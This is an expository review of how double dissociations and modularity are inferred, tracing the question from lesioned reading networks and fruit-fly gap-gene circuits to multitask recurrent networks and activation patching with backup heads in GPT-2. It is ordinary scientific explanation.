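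In his 1995 paper *Double dissociation without modularity*, David Plaut damaged a network that had learned to read words by their meanings. He did this to imitate deep dyslexia, in which people make errors such as reading "forest" as "tree". Plaut and Shallice had already built a recurrent network to model the disorder, giving abstract words fewer features of meaning than concrete ones. A feedback loop through a group of "clean-up" units pulled the network's rough first estimate of a word's meaning towards a learned meaning, which acted as an attractor.

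Removing connections on the path from spelling to meaning usually impaired the network's reading of abstract words more than concrete words, while damaging the clean-up loop usually did the reverse. But random damage in either place sometimes had the opposite effect. Two copies of the network with different damage to the same set of connections could therefore show a double dissociation, with one worse at abstract words and the other worse at concrete words. This could happen even though the network had no separate component for either kind of word.

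Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated the test in a simpler network, with a spelling layer connected directly to a meaning layer. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, then made ten copies of each version to serve as 100 simulated patients. In each patient, they randomly removed between 10% and 80% of the connections either from spelling to meaning or within the meaning layer. They then measured how far the network's output was from the correct meaning.

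Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning usually harmed performance on abstract words more, but at every level of damage some patients did worse on concrete words. Damage within the meaning layer harmed only concrete words disproportionately. Malharin and colleagues interpret this as a double dissociation without modularity in the spelling-to-meaning connections, with a partial division of labour between those connections and the ones within the meaning layer.

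However, their standard for a double dissociation was low. They counted any patient who did worse on one type of word, even if the patient was impaired on both, and a few out of 100 randomly damaged networks may show the unusual pattern by chance. But neuropsychologists often count disproportionate impairments too, and they may publish a case because it is unusual. The typical effects in both studies do reflect a real difference between the two sets of connections, but a researcher who picked two exceptional patients would miss that difference and instead infer modules for concrete and abstract words.

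Averaging over patients would help if they all had the same damage. In the simulations, the researchers knew which connections they had cut, but neuropsychologists rarely know which connections a patient has lost. This is one reason they study single cases.

Davies accepts that networks without the expected modules can produce double dissociations, but he denies that this refutes neuropsychology. He argues that neuropsychologists never needed double dissociation as proof, and that critics such as Van Orden are attacking a rule of inference that few ever held. A double dissociation supports separate modules when they explain it better than the alternatives do. Because simulations add alternatives, input-output patterns alone are now weaker evidence for choosing between theories, and much depends on whether each theory can also explain normal performance.

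Some replies to Farah also try to limit the force of her criticism. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) argues that neuropsychologists can give up the locality assumption without accepting that knowledge is spread across a network, and that many already have. Crusio (1997), in *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption*, finds her criticism convincing but complains that she offers no research strategy that avoids the assumption. He suggests studying how natural differences in brain anatomy relate to differences in behaviour. This would avoid the after-effects of injury, but it would show only correlations unless researchers also intervened.

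### Applying the criteria to strong feedback

By Fodor's criterion, a process is not a module if feedback brings in knowledge from the rest of the mind, but feedback within the process doesn't matter. The visual system could be full of feedback connections and still be encapsulated, as long as none of them conveyed the belief that the two lines are equal.

Sternberg says that his criterion, separate modifiability, generally rules out one process influencing another, because anything that changed the first would also change measurements of the second. He makes an exception for a process that works on information supplied by another. In that case, experimenters should measure what the process does with the information, rather than the information itself.

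The room with an automatic temperature controller shows how this can work. Let x again be the room's temperature and u the controller's output, with 2 units of heat from the sun. One factor is the controller's target, and the other is insulation, which halves the heat the room loses per degree. Once the system settles, the heat loss per degree equals (u + 2)/x.

| Target | Insulation | x settles at | u settles at | (u + 2)/x |
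|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | improved | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | normal | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | improved | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

The settled temperature depends only on the target, and the heat loss per degree depends only on the insulation. These pure measures show that the room and the controller are separately modifiable despite the constant feedback. Finding them required knowing about the sunlight and waiting for the system to settle, since better insulation warms the room for a while. An experimenter who recorded only u might conclude that the system had no separate parts, because the target and the insulation both change u and their effects on it aren't additive.

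Double dissociation is a less reliable guide in systems with strong feedback. The feedback can hide separate parts, because damage to either one may impair both functions. It can also produce selective impairments that don't correspond to any part, as Farah argued.

Learning after an injury also makes dissociations harder to interpret. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that read single words, then retrained it to imitate recovery. They were studying surface dyslexia, in which people have particular trouble reading uncommon words with misleading spellings. Just after the damage, the network showed this pattern only weakly, but retraining turned it into a strong dissociation. When psychologists test a patient months after an injury, any dissociation they find may therefore be due as much to relearning as to the damage.

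## Can functions be separable when the wiring is not?

Damage to the word-reading networks could impair the reading of one kind of word more than another, although neither kind had its own component. Something similar can happen in gene networks, where the proteins that some genes produce switch other genes on or off. Biologists often search the wiring of these networks for clusters, which are groups of genes with many links to one another and few to the rest. But some networks without clusters still do several distinct jobs, and a mutation may change one job while leaving the others almost unchanged.

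### Dividing up behaviour instead of genes

Jaeger and Monk (2021), in *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology*, propose dividing a system by its activities instead of its parts. They define a dynamical module as an activity with recognisable dynamics that stay much the same across a range of surroundings, such as oscillating or settling into one of two stable states. Once researchers have found such an activity, they can ask which genes and links produce it. Mutating genes one at a time can show which genes an activity needs, but in Jaeger and Monk's view it rarely explains how those genes work together.

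Two activities may depend on the same genes. Jaeger and Monk cite a computer search by Jiménez and colleagues for small networks that could do two different jobs. The networks ranged from "hybrid" ones, which had separate genes for each job, to "emergent" ones, which used the same genes and links for both. Most fell in between.

A computer can find the dynamical modules of a small Boolean network exactly, because every variable is either on or off. It lists all the network's attractors, then looks for patterns among a few variables that recur in several attractors. In one of Jaeger and Monk's examples, four attractors break down into six such patterns, and the groups of variables that produce them overlap heavily.

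Irons's Boolean model of cell division in yeast shows why it can help to intervene before looking for these patterns. Left alone, the model always ends up in the same cycle, which looks like a single module. But real cells stop dividing at checkpoints if, for example, their DNA is broken. Clamping the variables that control the checkpoints makes the model stop in various resting states, and comparing these reveals 13 patterns. Some variables always had matching states, so Irons could reduce the network to seven components, and then to four that still produced essentially the same cycle.

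### Four genes and three overlapping circuits

Continuous models are harder to divide because there is no finite list of states to search. Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, used a more practical method on the gap genes of the fruit fly, which help divide the embryo into segments. The four main gap genes are *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant*. Proteins from the mother, at levels that vary from head to tail, help activate these genes, which then repress one another. As a result, each gene is active in broad bands along the embryo. The edges of these bands stay still in the front 52% of the embryo, but further back they gradually move towards the head.

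Verd and colleagues started with a model that they had fitted to measurements of protein levels. They removed one gene at a time at the start of the last stage that the model covers, and checked which parts of the embryo still developed normally. Each region could do without a different gene:

| Distance from the head | Gene it can do without | Genes it uses | Edges of the bands |
|---|---|---|---|
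| 35–47% | *knirps* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *giant* | still |
| 49–59% | *giant* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* | still up to 52%, then moving |
| 61–75% | *hunchback* | *Krüppel*, *knirps*, *giant* | moving |

All three circuits have the same wiring. In each, three genes form a negative feedback loop, and two of them also repress each other strongly. This wiring can act as a switch or oscillate, depending on the strength of its links and the inputs from the mother's proteins. *Krüppel* belongs to all three circuits and every other gene belongs to two, so we can't sort the genes into separate groups that match the circuits.

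The model nevertheless implies a double dissociation. Removing *knirps* at this stage disturbs the back region but spares the front, and removing *hunchback* does the reverse. This is possible because the embryo contains many nuclei, each with its own copy of the network and its own inputs. In a network with only one copy, the same overlap between circuits could make it much harder to disable one function without disturbing the other.

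Verd and colleagues also varied how strongly *Krüppel* represses *hunchback*, a link that the front and middle circuits share. In the middle circuit, strengthening this link shifted the boundary between still and moving edges towards the head, then removed the boundary. In the front circuit, the edges stayed still however strong the link was. Unlike the front circuit, the middle circuit is close to a bifurcation, a point at which a small change in a rule alters the number or type of attractors.

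The link from *Krüppel* to *hunchback* can't be changed in one circuit without changing it in the other, but the change can affect one circuit more than the other. Evolution may have produced a similar selective effect. In a related fly, *Megaselia abdita*, *Krüppel* represses *hunchback* more strongly, and the moving edges extend forward to about 40%. To reproduce this in the model, Verd and colleagues also had to strengthen a second link, from *hunchback* to *giant*. Selectivity therefore depends on how far each circuit is from a bifurcation, and a test with one small change could make the circuits look more separate than they are.

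The evidence comes from removing genes in a model, not in embryos, though the full model fits a lot of experimental data. The three-gene circuits reproduce the full model well only between 35% and 63% of the way along the embryo. Further back, the circuit without *hunchback* fails to move one edge of a *giant* band, perhaps because that movement also depends on a fourth circuit outside the region the model covers.

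### Dividing a network by its feedback loops

Wiring can still be a good guide to which functions are separate if we look for feedback loops instead of dense clusters. Kadelka, Wheeler and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity of biological systems*, put two variables of a Boolean network in the same module if each can influence the other, directly or through other variables. Each module is what mathematicians call a strongly connected component. All feedback is therefore within modules, and links between any two modules all run in the same direction.

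Kadelka and colleagues prove that this division of the wiring also divides the dynamics. One of their examples has four variables:

next x₁ = x₂

next x₂ = x₁

next x₃ = x₂ AND x₄

next x₄ = x₃

Here x₁ and x₂ form the upstream module, and x₃ and x₄ form the downstream module. The only link between the modules runs from x₂ to x₃. If we write 1 for on and 0 for off, either pair on its own could stay at 00, stay at 11, or alternate between 01 and 10. With the link in place, the downstream pair's options depend on the upstream pair:

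| Upstream pair | What the downstream pair can do in the long run |
|---|---|
| Stays at 00 | Stay at 00 |
| Stays at 11 | Stay at 00, stay at 11, or alternate |
| Alternates | Stay at 00, or alternate in step with the upstream pair |

We can therefore find every attractor of the network by working out what the upstream module does on its own, then what the downstream module does for each of those behaviors.

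Unlike near-decomposability, this division guarantees that no change to x₃ or x₄ will affect x₁ or x₂, however large the change is or however long it lasts. The guarantee is one-way, because clamping x₂ at 0 forces both x₃ and x₄ to 0.

Kadelka and colleagues used this to choose interventions one module at a time in a 69-variable model of pancreatic cancer, with the goal of making the network settle in a state where the cancer cell dies. The model has three modules with more than one variable. Controlling one signalling protein, TGF-β1, was enough to fix the state of the upstream module. Controlling another protein, RAS, in both the cancer cell and a neighbouring cell fixed the state of the next module. The variables in the last module then had no changing inputs, so that module needed no intervention. The total of three interventions matches the minimum found by searching the whole network,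 although working module by module may sometimes require more than the minimum.

In simulations of networks with 60 variables, Kadelka and colleagues found that more modular networks tended to have more attractors. Among networks with the same number of attractors, those with more modules were more likely to return to the same attractor after a random flip of one variable. This stability benefits the system itself, as well as anyone who wants to control it.

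But this method is of little use when feedback runs through most of a system. Of 122 published models of biological networks, only 30 had more than one module with at least two variables. The four gap genes would form a single module, with the mother's proteins upstream, because feedback loops connect them all. A recurrent neural network in which every unit can eventually affect every other would also be a single module.

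### Following the effects of an intervention

Parmer and Rocha (2023), in *Dynamical Modularity in Automata Models of Biochemical Networks*, define a module as all the changes that must follow when someone switches one or more variables of a Boolean network on or off, whatever the states of the remaining variables. In a model of another fruit-fly network, switching on the gene *engrailed* for a single step causes changes that continue for four steps. If *engrailed* stays on, the changes continue for six steps and also switch on the gene *hedgehog* and its protein.

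Briefly shocking a variable can therefore produce a different module than clamping it. A variable may also belong to one module when it is on and another when it is off. Parmer and Rocha consider a network more modular when its largest modules of this kind overlap less.

Each way of dividing a network helps with a different question about interventions:

| Source | What a module consists of | What someone planning an intervention can learn |
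|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and Monk | An activity | Which activities a change in a link may alter |
| Kadelka and colleagues | Variables that share feedback loops | Which variables a change can never reach |
| Parmer and Rocha | A sequence of states | What must follow from switching or clamping a variable |

### Are attractors modules?

A philosophical proposal goes further than Jaeger and Monk and replaces Fodor's modules with basins of attraction. A basin is the set of starting states from which a system moves to a particular attractor. For example, a variable that follows the rule x' = x − x³ settles at 1 if it starts above 0 and at −1 if it starts below 0. The rule therefore does the same job as an "if, then, else" instruction in a computer program.

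*Commentary on "the modularity of dynamic systems"* argues that matching a program's behaviour isn't enough to justify replacing the program with attractors. A purely physical description can also specify a machine that runs any program written in LISP, but it may not be the description we need to understand how the machine processes information. We would also have to show that describing the system by its attractors explains at least as much as describing it by its program.

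The proposal has another weakness if modules are supposed to be parts that can be changed separately. The resting points at 1 and −1 belong to the same variable and depend on the same rule, so adding a constant of 0.2 to the rule moves both, from 1 to 1.09 and from −1 to −0.88. A new rule could differ only where x is below 0, but having two basins doesn't mean that a real system can be changed that way. A system can also be in only one basin at a time, whereas Fodor's perceptual modules can work simultaneously. Attractors help describe what the gap-gene circuits do, but we can't count a system's separate parts by counting its attractors.

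### Recurrent networks that learn many tasks

Artificial recurrent networks allow more direct tests, because researchers can alter any unit or combination of units and run the network again. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks to do many short tasks like those in psychology experiments. Some of the networks had clusters of units that specialised in particular tasks, and silencing a cluster impaired some tasks more than others.

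Whether clusters formed depended on the activation function, which converts a unit's total input into its activity. Clusters appeared in networks with softplus units, whose activity is always positive, but networks with tanh units, whose activity ranges from −1 to 1, had no clear clusters. Yang and colleagues concluded that it might be better to study the tanh networks through the state of the whole population of units.

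Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo continued this line of research in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024). A dynamical motif is a pattern of dynamics that does a particular job, and several tasks can share one. For example, every task that involves remembering a direction could use the same ring of stable states to store it. Driscoll and colleagues also suggested that a network might have functional structure that doesn't correspond to its individual units.

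Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested that suggestion in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They trained networks of 256 units, with either softplus or tanh units, on 11 of Yang's tasks until accuracy was above 95% on every task. They mainly compared two tasks, Anti and DM1, that have no obvious computation in common. In Anti, the network must respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus. In DM1, it sees two stimuli and must report the direction of the stronger one.

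They first used a measure from Yang and colleagues to see how specialised each unit was. If V_A and V_B are the variances of a unit's activity across trials of tasks A and B, its score is:

(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

A unit scores 1 if it varies only during task A, −1 if it varies only during task B, and 0 if it varies equally during both. Saha and colleagues counted a unit as specialised if its score was above 0.5 or below −0.5. By that standard, 74% of the softplus units were specialised, compared with 30% of the tanh units.

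### From single units to combinations of units

Two tasks can use the same units without interfering with each other, if they use different combinations of those units' activities. Suppose a network has only two units and carries a signal *a* for one task and *b* for another:

| Activity of unit 1 | Activity of unit 2 | What separates the signals |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | Sorting the units |
| *a* + *b* | *a* − *b* | A rotation |
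| *a* + *b* | *b* | A more general linear map |

In the middle row, both units respond to both signals, but their sum depends only on *a* and their difference only on *b*, much as the sum and difference of two rooms' temperatures behaved like separate "virtual rooms". The sum and difference are at right angles, so we can rotate the coordinate axes to line up with them.

In the bottom row, unit 1 minus unit 2 gives *a*, and unit 2 alone gives *b*. These combinations aren't at right angles, so we need a linear map that can stretch and slant the coordinates as well as rotate them. To remove *a*, we set its new coordinate to 0 and convert back, which leaves both units with activity *b*. Silencing unit 1 would also remove *a*, but it would disturb the activity that the network uses for *b*.

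Saha and colleagues did this with 256 coordinates, divided into a block for each task and a residual block for everything else. They trained each map so that a linear readout could give the right answers to a task from that task's block alone. Then they ran the network on new trials. At every time step, they converted its activity to the new coordinates, set one block to 0, converted back and let the network continue.

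This is a clamp on a subspace. In the new coordinates, clamping one block replaces that block's rules and leaves the rules for the others unchanged. Any reversible map, even a random one, would allow this, so separate changeability in this sense is guaranteed. The experiment tests whether the clamp has a selective effect.

To measure selectivity, Saha and colleagues calculate a double dissociation index:

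index = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0)

Ablating the block for task 1 lowers accuracy on that task by S₁, and ablating the block for task 2 lowers accuracy on task 1 by C₁. S₂ and C₂ are the corresponding drops for task 2. The index compares the smaller intended effect, S₁ or S₂, with the larger side effect, C₁ or C₂, and is 0 if that side effect is at least as large.

They also applied the method to ten tanh networks with a different job. These networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, and a cue told them which to judge. After training a general linear map, Saha and colleagues obtained these average accuracies:

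| Ablation | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion block | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour block | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Residual block | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The intended drops are 0.364 for motion and 0.314 for colour, and the side effects are 0.026 for motion and 0.036 for colour. The index for these averages is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Sorting the units and rotating the coordinates both gave an index close to 0 in these networks, so the motion and colour functions were separable only with the most flexible type of map.

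For Anti and DM1, the results were as follows:

| Method of choosing blocks | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sort units by their scores | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, silencing the units that looked most specialised for one task did too much damage to the other. A search for a better way to sort the units raised the index only to 0.08. But the rotation and the linear map both revealed a double dissociation, so the lack of specialised units did not show that the two tasks were inseparable.

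### How complete is the separation?

The highest index these networks could reach is below 1, because a network that has lost a function can still guess correctly, so 0.47 indicates more separation than it would on a scale that reached 1. The motion and colour task has only two possible answers, so a network that guessed would be right half the time. That would limit the index to about 0.37, and the observed 0.28 is three-quarters of that. For Anti and DM1, an answer within 36° of the target counts as correct, so random answers would be right a fifth of the time. With an intact accuracy of 95%, guessing would limit the index to 0.75. By this rough standard, separation is nearly complete in the softplus networks and substantial but partial in the tanh networks.

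The learned maps may also miss some of the separation that exists. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map can't do worse than the best rotation. But in the softplus networks, the learned linear map scored 0.70 and the learned rotation scored 0.73. A low index could therefore mean that training failed to find a good map, rather than that the functions are inseparable.

The opposite worry is that a sufficiently flexible map could create a separation that has little to do with how the network works. A general linear map of 256 coordinates has 65,536 adjustable numbers. Saha and colleagues tested this possibility in the motion and colour networks, where the learned maps had an average index of 0.261 in these tests. For each network, they tried 100 random maps that stretched the coordinates by the same amounts as the learned map, but in different directions. The random maps had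 an average index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. None of these maps did as well as the map trained on the true answers in the same network.

These controls are good evidence that the maps find something real in the motion and colour networks. But Saha and colleagues didn't run them on Anti and DM1, and some of their choices favour separation. During training they kept the version of each map that did best on a stand-in for the index, and the linear results they report for Anti and DM1 are the highest from several block sizes and settings. Still, the same procedure gave an index near 0 for other pairs of tasks, so it doesn't produce a separation for every pair.

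The results also do not show how long the effect of a single ablation would last. Saha and colleagues set the block to 0 at every time step, so the rest of the network could not restore its activity. If they had set it to 0 only once, feedback from the other blocks might have restored it.

### Finding information without testing its use

Saha and colleagues extended their claim to image and language models, but with weaker evidence. For the image models, they looked for one block that represented content and another that represented style, and trained each map on 800 scenes redrawn in 800 artistic styles. They then combined 100 other scenes with 100 other styles and checked which of these new images were closest together in each block. In Swin-Base, with a general linear map, an image's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style about 16 times as often as its neighbours in the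 content block. Neighbours in the content block shared its content about five times as often as those in the style block. Sorting the units instead gave ratios close to 1, and so did all three types of map in ResNets, an older family of image models.

Saha and colleagues looked for separate blocks for grammar and meaning in language models. In Pythia 410M, a small model, the meaning block was 94% less accurate than the grammar block at finding sentences with matching grammar. The grammar block was 66% less accurate than the meaning block at finding paraphrases. They point out that paraphrases often share words, which makes them easier to match.

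These results come from retrieval, although the paper's abstract describes them as dissociations under ablation. Saha and colleagues didn't, for example, remove the content block and check whether an image model could still recognise objects, which they suggest as a next step. They also used the blocks to predict people's brain activity. The style block did better in early visual areas and the content block in later ones but, like the retrieval results, this doesn't show what the models use the blocks for.

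In their own motion and colour networks, they used an older method to find the single direction in each network's activity that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and another for the colour evidence. Each direction accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in what it predicted, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. So an observer could have read motion and colour from these directions quite accurately, even though the networks didn't depend on them alone.

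### When tasks share a motif

Anti and DM1 are a favourable case for separation because they have so little in common. Saha and colleagues also tried two pairs in which one task includes most or all of the other. DlyDM1 is the same comparison as DM1 but with a delay between the stimuli, so the network has to remember the earlier one. CtxDM1 adds a second set of stimuli that the network must ignore. The highest index with a linear map was:

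| Pair of tasks | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Anti and DM1 | 0.704 | 0.472 |
| DM1 and DlyDM1 | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| DM1 and CtxDM1 | 0.048 | 0.002 |

Shared motifs would explain these failures. Suppose DM1 needs only a comparison motif, while DlyDM1 needs that motif and a memory motif. Removing the memory motif might lower accuracy on DlyDM1 by 0.6 without affecting DM1. But removing the comparison motif would lower accuracy on both tasks, perhaps also by 0.6. The index would then be 0.6 − 0.6, or 0, even though the memory motif was perfectly separable.

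A double dissociation between two tasks therefore requires each task to depend on something the other doesn't need, though they can still share a lot. Removing the residual block from the motion and colour networks lowered accuracy on both judgments by about 0.15, so each judgment depends partly on activity outside its own block. They are separable because each also depends on its own block.

Saha and colleagues found the same limit in an image model trained on pictures of handwritten digits. Their procedure separated the exact content of the pictures from their style, but not from the category of digit. The exact content of a picture determines which digit it shows, so a block with all the content must include the category.

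Sharing motifs limits how far tasks can be separated, but the motifs may be separable from each other. Saha and colleagues trained their blocks on pairs of whole tasks, so their results don't show whether they are. A better test would train one block for comparison and another for memory, each on several tasks that need it. If the motifs are separable, removing the memory block should impair every task with a delay and no others, while removing the comparison block should impair both DM1 and DlyDM1.

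## How are modules identified in language models, and how far can the tests be trusted?

Saha and colleagues knew which tasks they had trained their recurrent networks to do, so they could look for one block of activity per task. But nobody has a list of the functions a language model learns from general text, so researchers first have to decide what kind of part to look for.

Researchers looking for modules in a language model usually start from the layout of a transformer. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. These are followed by an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token on its own. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

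### Five kinds of unit

| Unit | How researchers find it | What the search itself tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster in the weight graph | Group neurons so that the strongest links fall inside groups | Nothing: it describes wiring |
| Subnetwork under a weight mask | Switch off as many weights as possible while one task still works | Whether the remaining weights are enough for that task |
| Circuit of attention heads | Replace or ablate heads and measure one behaviour | How each change affects that behaviour |
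| Feature direction | Look for directions that can rebuild the activity a few at a time | Nothing: it describes activity |
| Parameter component | Split the weights into pieces, few of which matter on any one input | Whether the output survives removing the other pieces in any combination |

Software can overwrite any weight in a network without changing the others, so clusters, heads and parameter components are easy to change separately. Feature directions are harder to change separately because they share weights. For most units, researchers therefore need to test only whether a change has a selective effect.

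Clusters in a network's weight graph, where neurons are points and weights are the links between them, are a poor guide to function. Saha and colleagues' tanh networks had separable functions but no groups of units that matched them, and weak links between clusters can still matter a lot.

A mask gives stronger evidence, since the network still does the task with the other weights switched off. But other tasks may depend on the remaining weights too. To test for a selective effect, researchers would have to delete those weights from the full network and check the other tasks.

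To find feature directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a model's activity from a few active features at a time. In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that a good reconstruction doesn't make the features unique. A written label for a feature may predict when the feature is active without showing what it does, and such labels can score well even on random structure. Similarly, an observer may predict a model's refusals from activity that doesn't cause them.

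### Activation patching, step by step

Researchers find and test circuits mainly by activation patching. Suppose a model reads "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to". The next word should be "Anna". This task is indirect object identification, and the usual score is the model's logit for "Anna" minus its logit for "Tom". A logit is the number a model gives each token before it converts them all into probabilities. To measure the effect of one head:

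1. Run the model on this clean prompt and record the score.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "After Beth and Carl left the office, David handed the keys to", and save the head's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the head's output with the saved one and let the later layers respond.
4. Subtract the new score from the clean score.

This version is called "noising". In "denoising", researchers run the corrupted prompt and copy in the head's clean output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) expresses the result as the share of the lost score that the copy recovers. If the clean score is 4, the corrupted score is 1 and the patched score is 2.5, the copy recovers half of the lost score.

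### Pure effects and interactions

Researchers have usually treated the effect from step 4 as the contribution of that head alone. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that it also includes an interaction with the rest of the model. The residual stream always carries information around the head, and later layers respond to the combination. There are four scores to compare, depending on whether the head and the rest of the model have their clean or corrupted values:

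pure effect = (head clean, rest corrupted) − (both corrupted)

measured effect = (both clean) − (head corrupted, rest clean)

interaction = measured effect − pure effect

Denoising gives the pure effect and noising gives the measured effect. Simple gates show how far apart they can be. Suppose a gate has one input from the head and one from the rest of the model, and both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

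| Gate | Both on | Head only | Rest only | Both off | Pure effect | Interaction | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the OR gate, the head could turn on the output by itself, but its score under noising is 0 because the other input is enough. In the AND gate, the head can't turn on the output by itself, but it and the other input each have a measured effect of 1 under noising, so the two effects add up to twice the total. Noising and denoising agree only when the inputs add together.

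Researchers can change one attention head separately even when it interacts with others, because the other heads keep their weights. But the effect of the change then depends on what the other heads are doing. Michael Wheeler left open how much of this dependence real brains contain, but researchers can measure it in a language model.

The size of the interaction depends on the prompts as well as the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that it equals δ_Mᵀ H δ_B, where δ_M is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in whatever bypasses the head, and H is the average curvature of the later layers' response.

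For example, suppose the later layers turn a total of z into a score of z + z², which has a curvature of 2. If the head's output and the bypass both go from 0 to 1, the pure effect is 2, the interaction is 2 and the measured effect is 4. If each goes only from 0 to 0.1, the pure effect is 0.11, the interaction is 0.02 and the measured effect is 0.13. The interaction's share of the measured effect falls from half to about 15%.

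Vaidyanathan and colleagues then ranked the attention heads in several models by each effect. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Task | Model | Difference between prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Name identification | GPT-2 small | Same two names, swapped | 0.919 |
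| Name identification | GPT-2 small | All names new | 0.509 |
| Name identification | GPT-2 medium | All names new | 0.15 |

On another task, in which the model completes a range of years with a later year, the correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. For these less similar prompts, the list of most important heads depends heavily on which way the researchers patched.

### Backup heads

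The name-identification circuit in GPT-2 small is a good check on these rankings, because Kevin Wang and colleagues had worked it out largely by hand. Their circuit, published in 2023, contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. "Name movers" copy the correct name to the output. Other heads detect the repeated name or steer the name movers away from it, and two "negative name movers" push towards the wrong name. Wang and colleagues found eight backup heads only by removing the name movers as a group and looking for heads that then had an effect.

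Here are the average effects of five of these heads, labelled by layer and head number:

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.48 | −0.37 | 0.11 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| L8H6 | Steers the name movers | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

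L9H9 ranks first among the model's heads by pure effect but only twelfth by measured effect. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect, but between 15th and 128th by measured effect. A search that keeps the heads with the largest measured effects could easily miss them.

Ranking by pure effect has the opposite fault. L5H5 drops from 2nd to 19th, and the eight other heads that help detect the repeated name all rank outside the top 26. These heads can do very little when the rest of the model is processing a prompt with no repeated name.

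A negative interaction suggests that a head is a backup, as in the OR gate, but doesn't show which component it backs up. If a head backs up the name movers, its measured effect should rise when they are removed. The effect hardly changes for three of the four heads that behave like name movers, including L10H10, but it rises from 0.05 to 0.31 for L10H2, whose own interaction is only −0.07. Another backup head, L11H2, normally lowers the score by 0.36 but raises it by 0.24 when the name movers are removed.

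These heads compensate within a single forward pass, whereas a spider that has lost a leg needs time to adapt. Researchers therefore cannot observe the initial damage before the rest of the model responds, unless they also hold the outputs of the later heads fixed.

Interactions between groups can be larger still. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with their outputs from the corrupted prompt lowered the score by 4.75, but doing this to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowered the score by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted. So whether those 118 heads help or harm the task depends on the state of the circuit.

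### When programs are too modular to test the method

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers whose workings they already know. The compiler Tracr produces such transformers from short human-written programs. It gives each variable in a program its own subspace of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in 129 of these compiled programs. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and input they tested. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. Interactions can arise when one operation combines two changing values, for example by comparing two counts.

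These programs are modular by design, so recovering the right circuit in them is an easy test for a method. Passing it is weak evidence that the method will work on a trained model, where a head's effect may come almost entirely from its interactions with other components.

### What interactions can be used for

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose reporting interactions, rather than trying to eliminate them or giving up activation patching. When a component's interaction is close to zero, its measured and pure effects are nearly the same, so it makes sense to describe what that component contributes by itself. The sign of a large interaction is a clue to the component's role. In GPT-2's name-identification circuit, heads with the same role mostly have interactions of the same sign.

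This is a good defence of modular descriptions because it treats modularity as a matter of degree that researchers can check head by head. The check also takes little compute. For one pair of prompts, a researcher needs one clean run, one corrupted run, and two patched runs for each of the 144 heads, or 290 in total.

But a small interaction is evidence of modularity only for the prompts and the component tested. When the two names are swapped, interactions in the name-identification task almost disappear. Patching with these prompts also ranks all four induction heads, including L5H5, outside the top 26, so choosing prompts that make the model look modular can hide parts of the circuit. A head with a small interaction of its own may also depend strongly on a particular group of heads, as L10H2 does. There are 10,296 pairs of heads to test and more than 10⁴³ possible groups. Vaidyanathan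 and colleagues accept that no exact search can cover all the groups, but they hope that clustering heads with similar interactions will suggest which ones to test.

### Splitting up the weights

The attention head may also be the wrong unit, so some researchers now look for modules in the weights themselves. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes three early methods. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original, with the aim of explaining each output using only a few of them. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition uses simpler components and learns to predict which ones matter. Local Loss Landscape Decomposition reconstructs how the output would respond to small changes in the weights, instead of reconstructing the weights.

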